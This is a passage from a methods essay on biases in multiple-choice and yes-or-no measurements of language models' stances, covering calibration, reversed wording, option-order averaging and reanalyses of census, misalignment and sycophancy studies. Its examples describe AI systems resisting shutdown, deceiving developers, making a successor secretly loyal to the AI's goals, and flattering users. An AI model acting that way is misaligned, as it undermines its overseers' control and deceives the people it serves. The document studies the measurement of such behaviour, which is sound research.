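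The log-odds for each question are the sum of a general stance, a lean toward the word "Yes", and a term specific to the question. The average estimates the first two combined. A model with a general stance of 2 and no word lean therefore produces the same table as a model with no general stance and a word lean of 2. The raw scores don't separate the two either, but using them doesn't require assuming which one is present.

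Subtracting the average is safe on a benchmark where each answer is right equally often. Developers can arrange this balance, but it is often only assumed. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) makes this assumption and says in its limitations section that the assumption fails in many realistic cases. *AnyJev Technical Report* states that its correction lowers accuracy when one answer is right far more often than the others. In a stance study, assuming that the answers balance out means assuming something about the result the study is meant to measure.

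Contextual calibration is less prone to this problem because it computes its baseline from a prompt with the question removed. It removes a model's stance only if that prompt still evokes the stance, as it might if the instructions mention AI or the worked examples concern obedience.

Al Ali and Libovický (2024), in *How Gender Interacts with Political Values*, studied six small Czech and multilingual models that fill in hidden words. The models' log-probabilities for "agrees" and "disagrees" rose and fell together (correlation 0.71 for one set of sentences), so neither was informative alone. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a line relating the two on 100 statements with no political content, then measured how far each political statement fell from that line. This correction would not remove a general political lean, but they found none, since ratings of statements about the same value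 varied widely.

The design is a clear improvement for stance work, but it still applies a correction estimated on one set of statements to another. It also assumes that agreement and disagreement with the neutral statements balance out. If most of them were pleasant truisms, the baseline would include some genuine agreement.

### Wording half the questions in reverse

The best reply to the erasure problem comes from survey research. If half the questions are worded so that "Yes" means accepting control and half so that "Yes" means resisting it, a general stance pushes the two halves in opposite directions, and a lean toward a word pushes them in the same direction. For a pair of such questions,

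lean toward "Yes" = ½ × (forward log-odds + reversed log-odds)

stance = ½ × (forward log-odds − reversed log-odds)

Suppose a model gives "Yes" 40% when asked whether an AI should accept shutdown and 20% when asked whether it should resist. The log-odds are −0.41 and −1.39. Their average, −0.90, is the lean, which is toward "No". Half their difference, +0.49, is the stance, which corresponds to a 62% share for acceptance. The acceptance question alone would have suggested mild resistance. Averaging over a set of such pairs cancels the stance, so batch calibration subtracts only the lean.

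Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, applied the same half-sum and half-difference to personality ratings from 56 instruction-tuned models. The lean toward one end of the scale accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% among people. Five models gave the same number to every item. A study with only forward items would have recorded these response habits as personality traits.

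A consistent lean toward one answer isn't always a habit. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models whether using a tool was a wise choice in a given situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room. All 16 said "Yes" less often than they should have. They then asked the models whether using the tool would be unwise, something to avoid or a mistake, so that "No" favoured using it.

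Three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B kept answering "No" when the wording was reversed, so their apparent caution was a bias toward the word. Seven models stayed cautious under all three reversed wordings, and the Gemma, Phi-4 and Mistral models among them switched to "Yes" on 75–90% of questions. The other five gave mixed results or answers too erratic to fit, though their average over wordings was still on the cautious side. Subtracting an average computed from the original questions would have treated all 16 models alike, correcting the bias in four but erasing a real tendency in at least seven.

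### Where reversed wording falls short

The two formulas assume that the lean toward "Yes" is equally strong in both wordings and that the reversed question means exactly the opposite of the original. *Measuring single constructs by single items*, a paper on human personality tests, says that balanced wording can't be expected to remove all indiscriminate agreement, partly because reversed items often contain a negation. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* argues that reversal is almost never a good way to deal with response bias in people.

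Models can also answer inconsistently when a question is negated. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five instruction-tuned models whether they agreed, and separately whether they disagreed, with statements about legal texts. A consistent model's "Yes" shares for the two wordings should add up to 100%, and a higher total indicates a lean toward "Yes". The total was between 120% and 130% for four of the models and 98% for GPT-4o. Braun nevertheless concludes that in English the models lean toward "No" with either wording. This conclusion rests on comparing the number of "No" answers with how often models chose the second option in a neutral version, even for the reversed wording, where "No" meant the first option.

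The same counts show that reversal does not necessarily recover the answer to a neutral question. When Llama-3.1-8B chose directly between the two options, it picked the first one 86% of the time. Combining its pooled answers to the "agree" and "disagree" versions with the formulas above gives 54%. The neutral version may also be biased, perhaps toward the option named first, so neither number is clearly right.

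*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that a small measured bias can hide larger ones. Across 20 moral dilemmas and ten recent assistant models, Huang compared "approve" with "oppose" questions, then repeated them with neutral labels such as A and B in place of "Yes" and "No". GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias toward either word (−0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1), but with neutral labels it strongly favored whichever label stood for the affirmative verdict (+0.42). In a yes-or-no question, "Yes" always stands for the affirmative verdict, so a bias toward the word can offset an opposite bias toward the verdict. The mix of biases differed so much between models that Huang rules out applying a fixed correction to answers from a question asked in only one form.

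Huang found that biases were large on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. A constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern, which supports working in log-odds. A correction of the same number of percentage points everywhere would be too small where the model was nearly undecided and too large where it had a firm view.

Some opposites also leave room for a third position. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) pairs statements of the form "They should" and "They should not" for 14 ethical scenarios. A consistent respondent can't accept both statements in a pair, but it can reject both, because an act can be neither required nor forbidden. A model that answers "No" both to "Should an AI resist shutdown?" and to "Should an AI help people shut it down?" may hold that an AI should stay out of the matter. Correcting with the half-sum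 would treat this view as a lean toward the word "No" and subtract it. Reporting the raw shares for both wordings beside the corrected stance shows readers when this might have happened.

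## Averaging over option orders: the census survey experiment

Order averaging corrects for label and position bias without an empty question or reversed wording. The researcher asks the same question several times with the options in different orders, then averages each option's probability over the runs. If every option appears equally often under every letter, a general preference for the letter A gives no option an advantage.

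### Choosing the orders

Full permutation runs every possible order. Rotation moves each option one place along and the last one to the front, repeating until every option has appeared once at every letter. A two-order swap runs only the original order and its reverse. Each order takes one run of the model, so the number of runs per question is as follows.

| Options | Two-order swap | Rotation | Full permutation |
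|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | 120 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 | 3,628,800 |

The procedures are identical when there are two options, but with more options, the procedures that need fewer runs leave some bias. Rotation keeps most options next to the same neighbours, so an option that benefits from following a weak alternative still benefits in most of the runs.

Averaging over the original and reversed orders leaves a different bias. Suppose a model adds a bonus to whichever of four options is labelled A. Over the two orders, the options that started at A and D each get the bonus once, and the two in the middle never get it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) shows that reversal fully cancels a bias that changes steadily from A to D but leaves any preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. On a scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly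 disagree", the outer letters label the strongest views, so the remaining bias could make a model look more extreme or more moderate than it is.

Full permutation is least natural for questions whose options form a scale. The polling organisation Pew Research does not randomise the options of such questions, because it regards their order as informative. Only the original order and its reverse keep a scale intact, so the researcher must either scramble the scale or accept some remaining bias.

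### Two ways to average Example 2

In Example 2, "accept" had a share of 0.70 as option A and 0.40 as option B. The arithmetic mean is 0.55.

The geometric mean multiplies an option's shares from the two orders, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to one. For "accept" this gives √(0.70 × 0.40) = 0.529, and for "refuse" √(0.30 × 0.60) = 0.424. After rescaling, the share of "accept" is 0.529 ÷ 0.953 = 0.555. With two options, this is the same as averaging the log-odds from the two orders.

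The half-point gap between the means is negligible here, but it grows with the label bias. The next table uses an invented model whose log-odds for "accept" are 1.0 without label bias, or a share of 73%. The bias toward A is added to the log-odds when "accept" is option A and subtracted when it is option B.

| Bias toward A | "Accept" as A | "Accept" as B | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
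| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% | 73% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% | 73% |

With a strong bias, the model puts nearly all the probability on label A in each run, so the arithmetic mean over the two orders is close to 50% whatever the model's preference. The geometric mean recovers the preference exactly, but only because the example assumes a constant bias in log-odds. One run with a probability near zero can also dominate the geometric mean, and a small change in the prompt can easily change such a probability tenfold. I would therefore be suspicious of either mean alone when the two differ widely.

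Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) used a third rule in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study of whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names. They had a language model judge whether a pair of replies reflected a harmful stereotype. It could answer A for one assignment of the replies to two groups, B for the opposite assignment, or C for no harmful stereotype. The judge strongly favoured A or B even after they swapped the replies, so they asked in both orders, took the smaller of the two matching probabilities for each verdict, and rescaled. In Example 2, the smaller probabilities are 0.40 for "accept" and 0.30 for "refuse", so the rescaled share of "accept" is 57%.

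Taking the smaller probability favours a neutral option that keeps the same position. Suppose the judge gives A 0.90, B 0.05 and C 0.05 in both orders. Arithmetic averaging leaves C at 5%, while the smaller-probability rule raises it to 33%. This rule suits a judge that should report a stereotype only when both orders support it, but in an opinion survey it would make a label bias look like neutrality. Eloundou and colleagues report that other ways of combining the two orders gave similar overall results in their study.

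### PriDe: estimating the letter bias from a few questions

Running every question in several orders takes a lot of compute, so Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe, which estimates the model's preference for each letter from a few questions and removes that preference from its answers to the rest. PriDe assumes that the probability the model gives a letter is a prior for the letter times a probability for the option's content.

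The researcher runs a small sample of the questions, for example 5%, in all their rotations and computes the geometric mean of each letter's probability over the runs of each question. Each option appears at each letter once, so the beliefs contribute the same factor to every letter, and rescaling removes that factor and leaves the prior. The researcher averages the prior over the sample, then divides the letter probabilities for the other questions by this average. Those questions need only one run each.

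In Example 2, the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities is √(0.70 × 0.60) = 0.648 for A and √(0.30 × 0.40) = 0.346 for B, which rescale to a prior of 0.652 and 0.348. Dividing by this prior gives "accept" a share of 55.5% in both orders, the same as taking the geometric mean of each option's probabilities. This match is guaranteed when the prior is estimated from the question being corrected, but on any other question it depends on the model having the same letter preference there.

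For 1,000 questions with four options, PriDe takes 1,150 runs (50 × 4 + 950), compared with 4,000 for rotation and 24,000 for full permutation.

PriDe has two advantages for stance work over calibration methods that use an empty question or a batch average. Its prior comes from real questions with real options, so it avoids the unfamiliar empty prompt that gave misleading results for Llama 3.1 8B. Also, "accept" appears as often under A as under B, so a general stance cannot affect the prior the way it affected the batch average in Example 3. However, PriDe cannot correct Example 3 itself, because "Yes" and "No" are both the labels and the answers.

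### What PriDe and reversal change

Ok and colleagues compared these corrections on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They first split a common measure of letter bias into two parts. The measure is the standard deviation of how often a model chooses each letter, over all questions and all rotations. A question on which the model sticks to one option adds one answer to every letter, so only questions whose answer changes can make the letters uneven. It follows that

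letter bias = flip rate × skew

The flip rate is the fraction of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The skew is the standard deviation of the letter frequencies among only those questions. A model that changes its answer on 60% of questions with a skew of 0.05 has the same letter bias (0.03) as one that changes on 10% with a skew of 0.30. The usual score therefore doesn't distinguish a model whose answers are mostly unreliable from one whose answers are mostly stable.

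The table below covers benchmarks with at least three options. "Reversal" multiplies each option's probabilities under one option order and its reverse, then picks the option with the largest product. The accuracy gap is the difference between the best and worst accuracy across letters when every correct answer is placed at the same letter. Ranking changes are the percentage of model pairs whose relative ranking on a benchmark depends on the rotation.

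| Method | Questions that stop flipping | Questions that start flipping | Accuracy gap (points) | Ranking changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% |
| PriDe | 3.5% | 2.7% | 9.6 | 15.4% |
| Reversal | 15.9% | 0.9% | 8.2 | 10.6% |
| PriDe, then reversal | 16.7% | 1.0% | 5.3 | 10.6% |

PriDe and reversal narrow the accuracy gap by similar amounts, but reversal also stops many answers from changing with the option order. PriDe leaves nearly as many answers changing as before and mostly spreads them more evenly over the letters. PriDe could be enough for a study that only reports an average over hundreds of questions, but a study that reports a stance on a single question about shutdown needs to run that question in several orders.

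Reversal raised accuracy by 2.8 points, but it also raised the share of questions on which models always gave the same wrong answer by 6.2 points. In about nine out of ten of those cases, the model settled on the option it had already chosen most often across the orders. Without an answer key, a researcher could easily mistake such an answer for a firm view, so the flip rate before correction should appear beside the corrected stance.

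Rotation also understates how often an answer depends on option order. On the models and benchmarks that Ok and colleagues ran in all 24 orders of four options, the flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over all the orders. The results ranked almost identically on both measures, so rotation is good enough for comparing models.

Some apparent order effects are noise when an assistant model's interface returns only sampled text. Ok and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol the same MMLU questions twice, and it changed its answer on 1.7% of them when the options stayed in the same order and 1.6% when the order changed. For gpt-6-luna the figures were 16.8% and 21.0%, so only a small part of its instability came from reordering. Base models scored by their probabilities don't have this problem, because the same prompt gives the same score.

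### Twenty-five census questions

The most important test of order averaging on survey questions comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey, on topics such as sex, health insurance, employment and income. They put each question separately to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, including the base models GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3, and tuned models up to GPT-4. They used the usual lettered prompt and rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to sum to one. They compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

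They measured how evenly a model spreads its answers by normalized entropy:

normalized entropy = −(sum of share × log share over the options) ÷ log k

where k is the number of options. It is 1 when every option has the same share and 0 when one option has everything. A 90–10 split between two options gives 0.47.

With the options in the survey's own order, a base model's entropy depended mainly on its size. Larger models spread their answers more evenly across the options, and each model's entropy was similar from question to question. The entropy of people's answers varies much more between questions. They divide almost evenly on the question about sex, but nearly all of them answer "No" when asked whether the person has given birth in the past 12 months.

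Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the labels, and measured this as A-bias:

A-bias = average share of the letter A over all orders − 1 ÷ k

In Example 2, the A-bias is (0.70 + 0.60) ÷ 2 − 0.50 = 0.15. All the models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which put almost all the probability on one letter. Tuned models had about as strong an A-bias as base models. Reversing the two options of the question about sex would have switched GPT-2's apparent population between mostly male and mostly female.

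In another experiment on five families of open models, the researchers shuffled the letters separately from the positions, as Zheng and colleagues did. Letter bias was more common than position bias, and it declined less with model size. The researchers guessed that models favored A because it often begins an English sentence. To test this, they replaced the label B with I, which begins sentences even more often, and small models then favored I. Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, reduced letter bias somewhat but increased position bias, so choosing better labels does not replace changing the option order.

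They then averaged each option's probability over all orders of the options, using at most 5,000 orders for questions with more than six options and at most 50 for OpenAI's models. The normalized entropy of the base models' answers rose to about 1 on every question, regardless of model size, meaning that the models spread probability almost evenly across the options, whether the question was about sex, insurance or recent births. The earlier differences between base models had come almost entirely from label and position bias.

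After averaging, tuned models' answers varied more from one question to another, so they did depend on content. They were still closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4's answers were the most similar to people's, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions. Tuning brought answers clearly closer to the census only in the largest models.

The census questions have a weakness as a test of opinions, because a question about "this person's sex", with no person described, has no better answer than an even split. The question about recent births does have a better answer, but base models did not give it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also repeated the experiment on two international surveys and the opinion polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and got very similar results. They left OpenAI's models out of these repeats because of the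 cost.

### Why even answers seem to represent someone

To find whose opinions a model reflects, researchers compare its answer shares with those of different groups and look for the closest match. If the model's answers are spread almost evenly across the options, the closest match will be the group whose answers are most evenly divided.

Suppose a model gives 50% to each of two options. In one group 55% of people choose the first option, and in another 90% do. For two options, Santurkar and colleagues' similarity score is 1 minus the difference in shares, so the model scores 0.95 with the first group and 0.60 with the second. The scores would be the same if the groups reversed to 45% and 10%, so the comparison measures how divided each group is and contains no information about which side the model takes.

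Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in all the surveys they used, and it was especially clear after averaging. It explains some well-known results. Santurkar and colleagues had found that base models best matched people who were lower-income, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and suggested that the models' internet training text might be the reason. Among the income, ideology and religious groups, these are the ones whose answers are spread most evenly across the options. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched poorly, have the least evenly spread answers among the age and marital status groups.

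I find this explanation convincing for base models but less complete for tuned ones. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 matched liberals better than moderates (0.721 to 0.705), although moderates were more evenly divided. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal views after tuning could also be an artefact of label and position bias, but they did not run text-davinci-003 on the opinion polls.

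### A ranking that survived reordering

Santurkar and colleagues had checked whether option order affected their results. They repeated the analysis with each question's options in one random order, the same for every model. They report that scores fell slightly but that the ranking of the models and the groups each model matched stayed largely the same. The table shows similarity to two political groups for two base models (ada and davinci) and two tuned ones.

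| Model | Moderates, survey order | Moderates, random order | Liberals, survey order | Liberals, random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.822 | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.787 |
| davinci | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.774 | 0.782 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.767 | 0.727 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.705 | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.708 |

The order of these four models is the same in every column, and the base models are closer to moderates in both versions. The score for davinci rose by about 0.01, so not all scores fell. Among all nine models, however, text-davinci-003 moved from last to seventh in similarity to moderates.

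This check shuffles the options once, while the census experiment averages over all their orders, so the two results need not conflict. Consider a model that puts 90% on A for every four-option question. After one shuffle, it still puts 90% on whichever option is now labelled A. Its answers are as concentrated as before, so its average similarity to any group changes little over hundreds of questions. Averaging over all the orders gives each option 25%, which removes the concentration. Differences between models in how strongly they favour a letter can therefore remain after one shuffle but disappear under averaging, as they did in the census experiment.

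If evenness explains the ranking of groups, the ranking should stay the same under both procedures, because an evenly divided group is closer to a nearly even model whatever the order of the options. The reordering check is good evidence that the survey's particular order did not produce the rankings, but it cannot rule out evenness as the explanation.

Comparing the two versions gives some support for a real liberal lean in text-davinci-003. The model was closer to liberals than to moderates in both, and the gap between its closeness to liberals and to very conservative people grew slightly with the random order, from 0.060 to 0.069. A full average over orders would be a stronger test.

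### Two readings of a near-even average

An averaged share near 50% may mean that the model has no stance, or that it has one but cannot express it in the lettered format because it chooses by letter or position instead of by the text of the options.

The second possibility is easy to quantify for two options. A model that always picks A chooses "accept" in one order and "refuse" in the other, so it scores exactly 50% on that question whatever its view. If it answers a fraction f of the questions by position or letter alone, and gives a certain answer at a rate r on the others, then

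averaged rate = 0.5f + (1 − f)r

With f = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the averaged rate is 0.40 + 0.18 = 58%. A model that never follows position and chooses the answer 58% of the time has the same averaged rate. The first model has a strong preference that shows on a fifth of the questions, while the second has a weak preference throughout. Anyone comparing rates of misaligned choices between models faces the same ambiguity.

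Rearranging the formula gives the rate on the remaining questions:

r = (averaged rate − 0.5f) ÷ (1 − f)

Researchers can measure f without an answer key by running both orders and counting the questions on which the chosen answer changes. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct 32 invented yes-or-no questions about records, in both orders. With labels showing the source of each record, the model got 45 of 64 answers right (70%) and changed its answer on 19 of the 32 questions. It was right in one order and wrong in the other on each of those 19, so it got all 26 answers right on the other 13. This gives f = 0.59 and r = 1. Without the labels, accuracy was 58%, and the model changed its answer on 27 questions but was right both times on the remaining five. The samples are tiny and the questions follow templates,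 but the results show how far average accuracy can fall below accuracy on consistent answers.

The rate r may not reflect the model's stance on every question, because consistent answers are likely to come from questions where its preference was strong enough to overcome the letter bias. Ok and colleagues found that answers change mostly where the two leading options are close in probability. On questions where the answer changes, the model may have a weaker preference, no preference, or even the opposite one.

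A model whose answer changes with the option order may still favor one answer. Ok and colleagues give the example of Phi-3-mini, a small tuned model, which they asked what type of energy a radiator gives off. It chose A in all four rotations, so heat, light, solar and electrical were each chosen once. Yet when "heat" was at B, C and D, it got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A got the rest. Averaging the probabilities puts "heat" first, though with a share of at most 55%. Counting choices hides this preference, which is a good reason to keep the probabilities when a model provides them.

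In the census experiment, small base models gave very uneven answers in each order but even ones after averaging, as happens when a model follows the letter. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the arithmetic mean, which a strong letter bias pushes toward 50% even if the model has an underlying preference, as the table of means shows. Their result is therefore strong evidence that the lettered format cannot measure a small model's stance, but only weak evidence that small models have none.

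Larger base models often gave nearly even answers before any averaging, so strong letter-following cannot explain those answers. The models could still have failed to connect the letters with the options, as GPT-NeoX-20B did on science questions, and so spread their probability evenly. The Llama 3 base models do well on lettered exams, so their even answers are better evidence that they have no strong default answer to these survey questions.

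A researcher can check this by adding easy factual questions to the survey, in the same lettered format and with the same number of options. If a base model picks the right answers in every order but stays near 50% on shutdown, it more likely has no stance, at least in its letter probabilities, which may differ from what it would write. If it also averages near 50% on the facts, the survey has measured the model's trouble with the format, and the cloze format is a better way to look for a stance.

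## Misaligned choices and sycophancy in base models

Some researchers use multiple-choice questions with lettered options to find out which actions a base model favours, and average over option orders to offset position bias. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining* to test whether training text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model more likely to choose bad actions.

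### Four models and 4,174 scenarios

The comparison used four base models with 6.9 billion parameters, which differed in what their training text contained about AI. The unfiltered model was trained on ordinary web text. For the filtered model, a keyword blocklist removed about 9% of the documents, including most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems took misaligned actions, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding shutdown, in one model's documents and aligned actions in the other's.

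Claude Opus 4.5, an assistant model from Anthropic, wrote 4,174 test scenarios from texts on AI safety. Each offers one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Claude based 2,671 scenarios on articles and podcasts and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the article-based scenarios, with about 2,800 of each kind per scenario. The textbook scenarios therefore test whether an effect extends beyond the situations the documents describe.

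Each scenario had eight prompts, covering four wordings, each in both option orders. The wordings differed slightly, such as in where the instruction to answer with a single letter appeared. All of them began by telling the model that it was an artificial intelligence and ended with "Answer: (", so that the next token should be A or B.

Appendix B of the paper gives these prompts but states a scoring rule only for a personality test in the same format, where the letter with the highest log-probability counts as the answer. The misalignment test probably uses the same rule, since its results are the rates at which models select the misaligned action. Appendix B does not mention length normalization, PMI or contextual calibration, so order averaging is the main correction.

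Liu and colleagues found that their base models chose the first listed option on at least 94.9% of the opinion questions in every set, and concluded that these answers could not count as value preferences. To avoid this, Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining, the last 50 billion tokens of training. Their models are still base models, but they were trained on far more multiple-choice questions than most.

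### The misalignment rates

The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action, in percent, averaged over the eight prompts. In the last two rows, the synthetic documents appeared only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end.

| Training text about AI | Article-based scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Misalignment text added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 |
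| Alignment text added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| Misalignment text added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 |
| Alignment text added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Tice and colleagues conclude that discussion of AI in training text affects how a model behaves, and that adding good examples works much better than removing bad ones. The standard errors are at most about 2 points, but they reflect only the variation between prompts, because the researchers could not afford to repeat the training with different random seeds.

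### How much position-following each rate allows

The formula for position-following in the previous section gives an averaged rate of 0.5f + (1 − f)r, where f is the fraction of questions that the model answers by position or letter alone and r is its rate of misaligned choices on the rest. Many combinations of f and r produce a rate of 45%.

| Fraction answered by position (f) | Misaligned choices on the rest (r) |
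|---|---|
| 0% | 45% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 0% |

The unfiltered model could therefore be almost indifferent between aligned and misaligned actions. It could also choose answers by their position on nine questions out of ten, and choose the aligned action whenever it responds to the content.

Since r cannot be negative, f is at most twice the averaged rate. The model with alignment text throughout had a rate of 9%, so at most 18% of its answers followed position, and at least 82% must have depended on the content of the options.

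The same reasoning puts limits on how often a model chooses consistently. For a given wording, a model can choose the aligned action in both orders, choose the misaligned action in both orders, or switch when the order changes. A switch adds half a misaligned choice to the average, whatever caused it. The next table gives these limits for the article-based scenarios, in percent.

| Training text about AI | Switches, at most | Aligned in both orders | Misaligned in both orders |
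|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 89.4 | 10.6–55.3 | 0–44.7 |
| Filtered | 61.8 | 38.2–69.1 | 0–30.9 |
| Misalignment text throughout | 98.4 | 0–49.2 | 1.6–50.8 |
| Alignment text throughout | 18.4 | 81.6–90.8 | 0–9.2 |
| Misalignment text at the end | 53.0 | 0–26.5 | 47.0–73.5 |

The model trained with alignment text throughout chose the aligned action in both orders at least 81.6% of the time, while the unfiltered model did so at most 55.3% of the time. On the textbook scenarios, the corresponding lower and upper bounds are 88.2% and 60.4%, so position-following cannot explain the difference in either case.

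Misalignment text at the end of training also had a real effect on the article-based scenarios, though the two models' ranges are only narrowly separated. The model trained this way chose the misaligned action in both orders at least 47.0% of the time, compared with at most 44.7% for the unfiltered model. On the textbook scenarios, the ranges overlap.

The effect of filtering is less certain. Suppose that both the unfiltered and the filtered model choose the misaligned action on 25% of the questions they answer by content. Their overall rates would still be 44.7% and 30.9% if the unfiltered model answered by position on 79% of questions and the filtered model on 24%. Filtering would then have changed how the model handles the format but not its preference. This is an extreme case, but the unfiltered model did have the largest order bias of the group. The rise from 45% to 51% with misalignment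 text throughout is even weaker evidence, because more position-following alone would move a rate of 45% toward 50%.

### What the order-bias check adds

Tice and colleagues measured order bias as the share of answers that went to the first option, and report that it was between 40% and 60% for most prompts. If a model always picks the first option on 20% of questions and answers the rest consistently, its first-option share is 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. A share of 60% therefore means that at least 20% of answers switch with the order.

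A first-option share of 50% is consistent with any amount of switching, including none. A model could choose the first position in both orders on half the scenarios and the second position in both orders on the other half. Its first-option share would be exactly 50%, but its answers would contain no information about which action it favours. Tice and colleagues don't report the flip rate that Ok and colleagues use, but they could calculate it from the answers they already have, since they ran every scenario in both orders.

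On the personality test, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on traits such as psychopathy. The paper suggests that the filtered model had a poor understanding of how an AI system should behave, which pushed its answers toward chance. That explanation is reasonable, but it could also apply to the unfiltered model's misaligned choices, since a rate of 45% on a two-option test is also close to chance.

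The flip rate could also help explain a result that Tice and colleagues leave unexplained. The model whose training data included misalignment text throughout became substantially less misaligned during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of misalignment text stayed the same. Midtraining is also when the models first get large numbers of multiple-choice questions, so the change could come partly from how the model uses the answer letters.

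Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) set a precedent for reporting consistency alongside an average in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 1,367 moral scenarios to 28 fine-tuned models, none of them a base model. They asked each question in six forms (three wordings, each in both orders), sampled answers, and weighted the forms equally. They also measured how much the answers varied between forms.

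On scenarios with an obviously better action, several small models were on average unusually close to an even split, but for different reasons that the averages alone do not show. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 gave confident answers that changed with the order and wording. Small models from Google and the BigScience project gave uncertain answers that stayed much the same when the order and wording changed.

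### If the researchers had scored the full actions

In the cloze format, the options' length and how common their wording is would matter instead of their order. The two actions in the successor scenario are well matched in length, with 39 words and about 260 characters each, so dividing by length would hardly change the choice between them, though it would pull their shares toward 50%.

Other pairs of answers could differ more in length. If the misaligned actions were usually longer, summed log probabilities would make every model look more aligned, and dividing by length might make every model look less aligned. Comparisons between models would be more reliable than the rates themselves, unless length decided the answer to nearly every question. Scoring option letters avoids the direct penalty on length, but a model can still favour an option with a longer description in the prompt, as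 Qwen2.5-VL-7B did with pictures of birds.

PMI could do more damage, because the synthetic documents may make the aligned actions more probable even without the scenario. Suppose the domain premise is "You are an artificial intelligence. Answer:" and the log-likelihoods are as follows (invented figures).

| Model | Action | After the scenario | After the premise | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | aligned | −100 | −110 | 10 |
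| Unfiltered | misaligned | −98 | −108 | 10 |
| Alignment text added | aligned | −80 | −92 | 12 |
| Alignment text added | misaligned | −97 | −107 | 10 |

The added text moves the aligned action from 2 behind to 17 ahead on raw scores, but only from a tie to 2 ahead on PMI scores. The PMI correction subtracts most of the training effect because the model now assigns more probability to aligned behaviour from an AI in general, not only in this scenario.

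Tice and colleagues want to measure that general expectation. They define a model's "alignment prior" as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour it draws on when acting as a particular character, such as an AI assistant. A premise that sets up the same character would remove part of what they want to measure. Order averaging avoids this problem because swapping A and B doesn't change the character or either action.

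### Do base models agree with the user?

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's stated view. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested for it by giving models a short biography of a user followed by a question. In one example, the user is a language researcher who rejects the claim that most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track. The model must choose between "(A) Agree" and "(B) Disagree" with that claim, and choosing B counts as sycophantic.

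Perez and colleagues counted how often models gave the sycophantic answer the higher probability. They found that sycophancy rose sharply with model size and depended little on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward answers that people prefer. The large models were already sycophantic before any RLHF, which the researchers thought unsurprising because internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

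In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic, at any size*, the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) doubted that a base model would have grounds for such confidence, because the prompt doesn't indicate whether this assistant flatters people. The blogger tested OpenAI's models on the questions about language research. The average probability of the sycophantic answer was 53.7% for the base model davinci and 53.5% for the newer davinci-002, and it did not rise with size. The tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were clearly sycophantic.

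The different scoring rules looked like a possible explanation. A model that gives the sycophantic answer a 55% probability on every question scores 55% if the researcher averages the probabilities, but 100% if the researcher counts how often that answer is the most likely one. When one of the paper's authors raised this, nostalgebraist recalculated the results by counting and got very similar numbers.

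Ending the prompt with "I believe the best answer is", as Perez and colleagues did, also made little difference. Davinci rose to 56.7% and davinci-002 fell to 52.6%. One reader ran the test on GPT-4's base model and also got 56.7%. Another suggested that the Anthropic models described as base models had already had some training to act like an assistant, but Perez replied that they had not. The most likely explanation is therefore that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models differ.

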